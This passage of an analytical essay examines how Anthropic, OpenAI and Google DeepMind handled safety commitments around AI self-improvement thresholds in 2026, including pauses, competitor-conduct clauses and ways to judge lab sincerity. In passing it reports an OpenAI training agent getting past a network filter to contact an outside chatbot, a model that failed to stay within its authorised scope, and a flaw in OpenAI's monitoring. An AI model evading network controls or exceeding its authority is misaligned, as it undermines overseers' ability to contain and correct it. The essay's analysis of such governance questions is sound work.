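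On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish a report "in the coming weeks" with its own analysis of its pace and its position under its policy. On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Neither the promised report nor a new version of the policy appears to have come out by the end of the month. A revision may be coming. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors it was considering one to keep humans in control of frontier development, and that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

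The policy's 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model may not apply yet. The November determination concerned models that Anthropic expected to build, so the company could argue that the 30 days haven't begun.

### The delay until January

Anthropic took its most concrete step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training, and wanted time to improve its alignment work and the protection of its model weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti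 le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

The company was also moving more than 100 people to safety and security projects, on top of dozens who had already moved. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It said that before adopting significant new algorithms, it would assess whether they were safe and whether staff could still monitor models trained with them.

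These steps go beyond what the policy required of Anthropic at the threshold. Anthropic had already completed one of the required items. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company reached its goal of finding more weaknesses in its own filters than its bug bounty participants do. That test covered its filters against biological weapons.

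The delay was a narrow pause that held back a single training run. It wouldn't by itself stop Anthropic from using its existing internal models for research, and METR had attributed most of the recent acceleration to such use. The trial of a 14-day wait before new models can help build their successors may therefore address the danger more directly, depending on how broad its exemption for safety work is.

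Holding back work was also voluntary for Anthropic in November 2026, and it could decide which work to hold back and for how long. This is the main difference from the policy it had before February. Under that policy, version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop training models at the equivalent threshold if it lacked security against state-level attackers, unless it invoked the footnote about rivals. Amodei's wish to protect the weights better suggests that Anthropic wasn't yet satisfied with its security.

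### Whether Anthropic had a significant lead

Anthropic's promises about competitors cover models it has or is about to have. It expected to have models past the threshold soon, so the promises should already have applied. The first would have required a delay if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model, for as long as it believed its lead was significant.

Some evidence suggested that Anthropic was ahead. It was the only company that had declared it had met a research automation threshold. OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was sixteen months away. But Anthropic had met its own threshold by speeding up human researchers, without an automated one, and OpenAI could do the same well before 2028.

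Amodei's own account of the race makes it difficult to claim a significant lead. He said that a six-week delay was substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks would use up half of the lead. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its business would lose to rivals if it did not "close the loop" by having AI improve AI. If Anthropic believes this, it can hardly also have clear evidence that no rival will soon automate its own research.

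The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival at or near the threshold can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic probably didn't have that evidence in November 2026, because METR and Redwood Research had recently found a serious flaw in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI's embedded assessments had only just begun. So probably either at least one rival couldn't show that it had contained the risk or Anthropic couldn't tell whether they all could, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in either case.

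Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly which situation it thought it was in. Its policy allowed it to continue without citing any competitor, so it didn't have to. If its November decisions did depend on its rivals' conduct, it didn't declare this, and nothing published so far could confirm it.

Rivals' conduct did affect Anthropic's general position. In June, the company said that it would slow down or pause only if the other companies near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware, and that a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead. In October, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, it told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but that the rest of its plan for pacing had to apply across the industry. The November delay went further than either statement, because Anthropic held back a training run without any matching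 promise from its competitors, despite having said that acting alone would achieve little.

Anthropic did not need to rely on competitors' conduct in its August Risk Report because it judged the risk low in absolute terms. It might have to do so in a report where it judged the risk high.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI still had a rule requiring it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its Astra model was the first to test that rule.

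On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused whatever work on the model didn't meet its stricter security requirements. Then, for two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it formally designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began giving selected customers access. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

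The formal designation brought no visible halt. Most of the stopping happened earlier, while OpenAI was still unsure, and the largest run resumed four days before the designation. OpenAI could argue that this order was right because pausing at the first suspicion is more cautious than waiting for certainty, and because, if it had already specified adequate safeguards by 1 September, it had met the condition for ending a halt before the halt began.

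But the order also lets the company control when the rule takes effect. It can work on a model that may be Critical, write the standard the model will have to meet, and make the designation when the safeguards are ready. If OpenAI treats self-improvement the same way, a Critical designation probably won't be followed by a stop, and outsiders would have to look for restrictions in the weeks before it.

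OpenAI didn't need its competitor-conduct clause for any of this and never announced that it was using the clause. It added safeguards for Astra, and on 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework that contained both the halt provision and the clause.

### OpenAI's later pause and the model it withheld

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted eleven days.

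OpenAI's decision to stop is the most significant example of restraint for this threshold so far, because it restricted what the models did inside the company. The clause envisages the opposite case, in which a company proceeds because it knows that other laboratories lack comparable standards. OpenAI said it had stopped without knowing whether others had such standards.

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company did so because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision was costly for a company with paying customers, but it is less reassuring for automated research. Withholding a release does not in itself prevent a company from using the model in its own laboratory, where a tendency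 to exceed its authority could do the most harm.

### Where OpenAI stands on self-improvement

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

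An AI intern sounds much like OpenAI's High level of self-improvement, at which every researcher has the equivalent of a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But an intern that often needs help may be less useful than a mid-career engineer, and the High level depends on how much the system helps OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, not on the length of the tasks it completes.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have declared that any of its models has reached High or Critical in self-improvement. Its public position is that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. That position doesn't address the High level, which OpenAI's systems could reach while still far from full autonomy. A model that reached High would need only stronger security controls, so declaring it would place little burden on OpenAI and would help outsiders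 judge how much time remained before the stricter rule applied.

Google DeepMind has said even less. It supported Amodei's call for slower progress, according to The Indian Express, and Tahiti Infos lists Google among the companies that have disclosed unplanned or forbidden behaviour by models in testing since July. It doesn't appear to have announced whether any model has reached either of its levels for AI research. Its framework would rarely require it to tell the public, so its silence is little evidence either way.

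### No declared invocation

By the end of November 2026, no developer appears to have publicly declared that it was using a competitor-conduct clause to proceed with weaker safeguards. The year's main decisions fall into other categories:

| Decision | Developer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing firm requirements at the research threshold, February | Anthropic | Change of rule |
| Restricting work on Astra and delaying reinforcement learning, August | OpenAI | Partial pause |
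| Rewriting the framework, announced in August | OpenAI | Change of rule, not yet complete |
| Continuing with Astra after designating it Critical, September | OpenAI | Going ahead, on the view that tighter controls satisfied the halt rule |
| Stopping training, evaluation and tool use, September | OpenAI | Pause |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Withheld release |
| Continuing research after meeting the threshold, November | Anthropic | Going ahead because the policy no longer forbids it |
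| Delaying pre-training until January | Anthropic | Partial pause |

The finding is most informative about OpenAI, which would have broken its own framework if it had used its clause without publicly acknowledging it. But OpenAI can also consider other companies' systems when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't have to announce that.

For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the lack of a declaration is much weaker evidence. Google DeepMind can accept security below its recommended level on the grounds that other companies' security is no better, and it can do so without telling the public. Anthropic never publicly used its old footnote, and in February it removed the requirements that the footnote could have released it from.

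Safeguards can also lapse by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that this affected 133 million conversations, and according to ai.rud.is, the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The lapse had nothing to do with a rival's conduct, but during those eleven months, anyone honestly comparing Anthropic's safeguards with a competitor's would have credited Anthropic with protection it didn't have.

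Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. It will be the first required to cover Anthropic after it crossed its own threshold. If Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct to justify continuing, its policy requires it to disclose that in the report.

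## Would invoking a clause refute the case for safety-motivated labs?

If Anthropic cites its rivals in that report, critics will probably call its founding argument a pretext, while defenders will say the company is acting on that argument. Both could quote the founders. A safety-motivated lab is defined by the claim that its building frontier AI makes the technology's arrival safer, and the founding texts of Anthropic and OpenAI contain two versions of this claim. The first is that a careful developer should hold a place at the frontier, and the second adds that this developer will hold back when the danger comes.

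### Two versions in the founding texts

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company exists largely because safety research needs frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need to use them to produce compelling evidence of the danger. OpenAI's Charter (2018) likewise says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and advocacy wouldn't be enough. We refer to this argument as the frontier case.

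The same texts also contain the case for restraint. Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would "only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold if safety standards can be met". It also described a pessimistic scenario, in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Because signs of that scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic wrote that it should always act as if it might be in it, unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

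In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic's role would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI, which falls short of a clear promise to stop alone. But the company's planned promise about thresholds concerned its own models and included no exception for rivals' conduct. Amodei was still making the case for restraint in November 2026, when he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

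Anthropic's first model shows how the two versions can coexist. The company trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This was real restraint, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, but the decision also depended on what rivals had already released. It was compatible with both versions because Anthropic held back only a product, and its researchers kept the model. At the research automation threshold, holding back also means giving up some of the research.

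### The promise to stop and assist a careful rival

One passage in the Charter makes a rival's conduct a reason for OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI feared a race without time for precautions in the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. So it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

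A developer could consistently make this promise and also have a competitor-conduct clause, because it would help a careful rival that was ahead but continue its own work if the rival was careless. Both provisions make sense for a developer that cares about how AGI arrives rather than who builds it. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. A developer that kept only the competitor-conduct clause would look much more interested in its own position.

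The promise would be hard to trigger in a close race. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 55%, Anthropic would pass the numerical test, but OpenAI could still reasonably expect to build it first. OpenAI would also have to regard Anthropic as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter gives nobody else a say in that judgement.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the promise, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, to reassure people about its incentives. But in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor, as its new principles left the promise out. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI had also dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

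The first omission has a charitable explanation. Euronews quotes Altman as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If the main danger is a single winner, helping one project to win is no longer obviously good. Still, OpenAI left out the founding promise that could have led it to lose its place at the frontier, and kept its competitor-conduct clause.

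### What each version predicts at the threshold

According to the frontier case, a developer's place at the frontier makes its safety work possible. If its safeguards aren't ready and a rival is continuing, the developer would lose that place by stopping for long. The frontier case therefore implies that the developer will go ahead with the best safeguards it can have without falling behind, and invoking a competitor-conduct clause fits this well.

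In the restraint case, the developer promises to stop when its models become dangerous and it lacks adequate safeguards. It made that promise for when its models reach the threshold, so invoking a clause then conflicts with the promise.

A developer can avoid the conflict by stating the exception for rivals in advance, but this makes the promise much narrower. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 30% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless is about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). A promise to hold back unless some rival is careless would then apply in only about a quarter of cases.

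| What the developer does | Frontier case | Restraint case |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses until its safeguards are ready | Fits only if it can pause without losing its place | Fits |
| Invokes a clause and spends heavily on safety | Fits | Conflicts, unless it announced the exception beforehand |
| Invokes a clause and spends little on safety | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Stops competing and helps a careful rival | Fits only if the rival would do the safety work as well | Fits |

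A company that keeps its place at the frontier but does little safety work there has lost its justification under either version of the frontier case. The third row matters because people sometimes treat that case as permission to do anything that keeps a company in front.

### Three claims to keep apart

Invoking a clause might be evidence that the lab is insincere, that its reasoning is wrong, or that founding it was a mistake. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a lab could sincerely care about safety and be wrong that going ahead reduces the risk, while a cynical lab could go ahead for the money and happen to reduce it.

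The lab's reasoning is sound if going ahead lowers the total risk. Whether it does depends on the probabilities in the leadership argument, not on anyone's motives. Invoking a clause reveals little about those probabilities. At most, it shows that the lab believes they favour going ahead, or wants others to think so.

Whether founding the lab was wise depends on everything it has done since. As an illustration, the lab's research and good influence might lower catastrophic risk by 3 percentage points, while its contribution to the race raises it by 4. Holding back at the threshold would lower the risk by a further 5 points. Founders who thought there was a 50% chance that the lab would hold back could expect a net reduction of 1.5 points. If the lab goes ahead instead, it will have raised the risk by 1 point.

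On these figures, founding the lab was a good bet only if the chance that it would hold back was above 20%. Invoking the clause can therefore show that the bet failed, even if the founders were sincere and their estimate was reasonable at the time. It doesn't show this for a lab whose research and influence outweighed its contribution to the race even without holding back at the end.

### The argument that it refutes the case

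Critics can argue as follows:

1. A safety-motivated lab asks people to accept that it builds dangerous technology because it will behave differently from an ordinary company when the danger arrives.
2. At the research automation threshold, the danger has arrived.
3. A lab that invokes a clause goes ahead because its rivals are going ahead, which is also what an ordinary company would do.
4. The lab therefore hasn't behaved differently, and its justification fails.

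Premise 1 accurately describes the restraint case, which led many people to support Anthropic, as the dispute over its broken promise showed. A defender of the frontier case would reject the premise, because under that case the lab's obligation is to produce better research and safeguards, not to stop.

Premise 3 is the weaker one, because two companies can go ahead for the same reason but in very different ways. One might publish its evidence, accept slower research for the sake of monitoring, and campaign for a law that would stop it from going ahead. An ordinary company would be unlikely to do all that. The premise is true of a lab that cites its rivals and changes nothing else.

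Some critics think the reasoning is bad because it can always be used to justify continuing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that pointing to worse companies will become a "basically universal excuse" for going forward, however risky that is. He also quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who argues that once a company has decided that the race is better with it taking part, "you can never decide not to race".

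"Never" is too strong, because the leadership argument fails for a lab that is no safer than its rival. But the lab itself estimates both its own risk and its rival's, and it is likely to underestimate its own. Lovely is right that nothing outside the lab forces it to notice when the argument no longer holds.

thezvi did offer Anthropic a way to prove him wrong. If it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, he promised to say publicly that he had been mistaken. Delaying one training run from November to January probably falls short of that, although it is closer than he seemed to expect.

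Another objection comes from virtue ethics and doesn't depend on consequences. thezvi credits Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, with observing that virtue ethics gives a reasonably strong case against imposing "material existential risk on the planet". On this view, a responsible person doesn't impose such a risk, whatever others are doing. If founders justified their lab by their own character, invoking the clause would damage that justification even if it reduced the total risk. But both founding texts rely more on predicted consequences than on character, so this objection is better as a criticism of the founders' ethics than as evidence that they contradicted themselves.

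### The argument that it fits the case

Defenders start from the lab's purpose:

1. The lab exists to lower the total risk from AI, and avoiding responsibility for its own share isn't the aim.
2. A rival will build dangerous systems whether or not the lab stops.
3. If the lab stopped, the world would lose its research and influence and still face the rival's systems.
4. Going ahead is therefore what the purpose requires.

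Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the February policy in nearly these terms. He said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that Anthropic would probably lose its relevance in a scenario where others went ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". But a lab with poorly controlled research agents does add risk, so the argument has to be that the lab's benefits outweigh that risk.

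The argument has some support outside the companies. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher davidad, who thinks voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that by 2026 racing had become the right move for safety as well as profit. But he was writing about the politics of early 2026. By the autumn, the heads of several leading companies were asking for a slower pace, which weakened his reason for giving up on cooperation.

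The defenders can also cite *Core views*, where Anthropic wrote that it couldn't let excessive caution confine the most safety-conscious researchers to systems "far behind the frontier". But a pause of a few months wouldn't put them that far behind.

People who accept that a rival's conduct can justify continuing may still reject an ordinary invocation of a clause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Premise 2 would then rest on evidence, because someone would have tested whether the rival would stop.

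I find the defenders' argument convincing for the frontier case but not for the restraint case. A lab that invoked a clause could truthfully say that it was following the frontier case. But it couldn't also claim the trust it had earned by promising restraint, unless it had made the exception clear at the time.

### Whether the labs helped create the race they cite

A lab that cites a dangerous race may have done a good deal to start it. Anthropic reports in *Core views* that its founding team worked out how predictably AI systems improve with scale, and then led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. It also said there that it generally didn't publish its work on capabilities, because it didn't want to speed up progress. According to thezvi, conversations with employees led many people to believe that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier at all, but by 2026 its models were "very clearly the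 frontier".

Andy Matuschak finds *Core views* unpersuasive for a related reason. In his published notes, he writes that Anthropic doesn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, who would all gain from going faster, or explain how its actions would affect other laboratories. He thinks that if the company expected to resist those incentives, it needed to justify that at length.

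The objection is most damaging to the claim that founding the lab was wise. Suppose a rival's systems would have carried a 12% risk of catastrophe if the lab had never existed, but carry a 20% risk because the lab sped up the race. By going ahead, the lab can use its influence to reduce that risk to 15%. This is 5 points below the current risk but still 3 points above what it would have been without the lab, and it doesn't include the risk from the lab's own systems.

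The decision at the threshold can't change the 12%. The rival already exists, whoever encouraged it, and stopping now wouldn't undo that. So even if founding a lab was a mistake, continuing can still be right. But if the lab's earlier releases made rivals hurry, its next one probably will too, and the lab should include that effect in its forecasts. It is also fair to ask more of a company that helped cause the problem, starting with support for rules that would end the race.

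Anthropic answers that rapid progress followed predictably from spending more on computing power, so others would have done the same anyway. This may be true of the general direction, but it is much harder to know how many years sooner that progress came because of the founders' work.

### Whether the case could ever fail

If pausing shows that the lab is careful and invoking the clause shows that it is responsibly staying in the race, it seems nothing the lab does could count against it. This objection is serious for a lab that decides afterwards which version of the case it was following.

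But a case can permit several actions and still make some more likely than others. A flu diagnosis doesn't rule out a normal temperature, but a normal temperature is evidence against it. Similarly, a lab that puts safety first might pause or go ahead with costly safeguards, but is unlikely to drop its safeguards without saying so.

Amodei has explicitly stated one condition under which the case would fail. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote, as Lifland quotes him, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice if it were false and then stop. The doubt is reasonable because the condition depends on what Anthropic believes, which outsiders can't observe.

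The burden of proof also seems to have moved. In 2023, Anthropic said it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Under Amodei's condition, the company continues until it believes that safety is impossible.

### A worked example

An observer can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much to learn from what a lab does. The two hypotheses are that the lab puts safety ahead of keeping its competitive position when they conflict, and that it does the reverse. The observer starts with even odds and estimates how likely each kind of lab would be to respond in each of four ways at the threshold. The estimates are illustrative.

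| What the lab does | If safety governs | If position governs | Ratio | Confidence that safety governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 35% | 5% | 7 | 88% |
| Invokes a clause and keeps costly safeguards | 35% | 5% | 7 | 88% |
| Declares an invocation and does little else | 25% | 40% | 0.625 | 38% |
| Lowers its safeguards in silence | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 9% |

The last column is the starting odds multiplied by the ratio, expressed as a probability. After a pause, even odds (1 to 1) become 7 to 1, which is 7 out of 8, or about 88%.

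A costly invocation is as reassuring as a pause here, because each is seven times as likely from a safety-governed lab as from a position-governed one. Knowing only that a lab has openly invoked a clause is weak evidence. A safety-governed lab would do so 60% of the time and a position-governed one 45%, so an observer who starts at 50% that the lab is safety-governed should rise only to 57%. An observer who learns that the lab went ahead, but not how, should drop from 50% to about 41%.

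The example also shows that the case can fail. The observer expects a pause 20% of the time, a costly invocation 20%, a bare declaration 32.5% and silence 27.5%. Weighted by those chances, the observer's four final confidence levels average exactly 50%, which is the starting level. So if some responses would raise the observer's confidence, others have to lower it.

### How far the result depends on the inputs

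People who already trust or distrust a lab will reach different conclusions from the same conduct:

| What the lab does | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, or invokes with costly safeguards | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| Makes a bare declaration | 14% | 38% | 71% |
| Stays silent | 2% | 9% | 29% |

A critic who sees a 20% chance that safety governs a lab's decisions should think it more likely than not after the lab makes a pause that hurts it. An admirer who starts at 80% should think it unlikely after discovering that the lab let its commitments lapse without saying so. A declaration alone leaves both roughly where they started, so they will probably still disagree.

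The estimates for each kind of lab matter just as much. Costly safeguards can be good advertising, especially for a company that sells itself as careful. If a position-governed lab would choose them 20% of the time instead of 5%, and make a bare declaration 25% of the time instead of 40%, a costly invocation raises confidence to only 64%. A bare declaration is then no evidence either way, since both kinds of lab are equally likely to make one.

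A safety-governed lab that firmly believed the leadership argument would seldom pause. If it paused 10% of the time and chose a costly invocation 60% of the time, a pause would raise an observer's confidence that the lab is safety-governed to 67%, and a costly invocation would raise it to 92%. So the right conclusion about the lab's motives depends partly on what the lab believes about the race.

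Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret, because outsiders may not discover it for months and a lab can be silent because its rules, like Anthropic's, don't require it to cite a rival. If a safety-governed lab with such rules would stay silent 30% of the time, and a position-governed one 50% of the time, silence lowers confidence that the lab is safety-governed only from 50% to about 38%.

Observers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signs, each twice as likely if safety governs the lab's decisions, would raise confidence from 50% to 80%. If the second sign is only a press release about the first, confidence should rise only to 67%. All of these figures measure confidence in a lab's sincerity, so even a lab that reaches 97% could be wrong about the risk.

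### Marks that separate the cases

An invocation that fits the case for a safety-motivated lab should look different from one that merely protects its position:

| What to check | More likely if safety governs | More likely if position governs |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of disclosure | Before the lower safeguards take effect | Afterwards, or once a leak forces it |
| Evidence about the rival | Specific, dated and open to correction | General remarks about competition |
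| Level of safeguards | Above the rival's by a stated margin | Level with the weakest rival's |
| Costs accepted | Lost sales, speed or computing power | Only costs that also help the business |
| Binding rules | Support for a law that would have stopped the lab too | Support only for rules it already meets |
| Condition for stopping | Published, and observable by outsiders | None, or one that depends on the lab's own beliefs |

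Early disclosure is more useful if an outsider can vouch for it. When METR assessed Anthropic, it kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A lab that invokes a clause could give an evaluator the same right. Readers still wouldn't see the secret evidence, but they would know whether the decision depended on it.

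How the lab treats its evidence about the rival may be even more revealing. A lab that would prefer to hold back should be glad to learn that its rival is more careful than it thought, so it has good reason to show the rival its findings and ask for corrections before acting, while a lab looking for permission to continue has a reason not to ask.

thezvi objects to judging a company's level of safeguards against a careless competitor's, because "reality does not grade on a curve". In a companion post, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who proposes a harder test. Wildeford thinks Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has largely failed if it doesn't meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry, at least while it is in front. An advantage of this test is that Anthropic wrote the standards, though the test is demanding because Anthropic says it can't meet them alone.

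Sacrifice is the most disputed sign that a lab is motivated by safety. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and one of his critics, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's evidence against Anthropic includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating its research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He noted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

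The size of a sacrifice matters less than whether a lab governed by its competitive position would have made it too. Refusing Chinese customers loses sales, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of Chinese rivals. Delaying a finished model is harder to explain as a competitive move. The computing deals are weak evidence for Calvin's view, because a safety-motivated lab trying to stay at the frontier would be expected to make them too. The remark about second place is stronger evidence, since Amodei himself accepts that a company can influence others without leading.

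Amodei's November proposals are a good sign for binding rules. He wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from liability. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an earlier proposal of his, under which a model that reached a set capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. A law like that would remove the choice that a competitor-conduct clause leaves to the lab. However, the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden significant parts of state law, so the company's private lobbying matters as much as its chief executive's published proposals.

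The condition for stopping is the easiest of these marks to provide, but no lab has provided a good one. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic's founders warned investors in a letter that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities. This should make stopping easier, because shareholders can't claim they weren't warned, but the letter doesn't specify when the company would stop. thezvi reports that Karnofsky has set out, in an unpublished document, the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it.

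A lab would have to publish its condition early for the condition to be useful. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A usable condition might commit the lab to stop using its research agents if its monitoring misses more than one in a hundred planted acts of sabotage, and to resume only when an outside evaluator has confirmed that the monitoring has been fixed.
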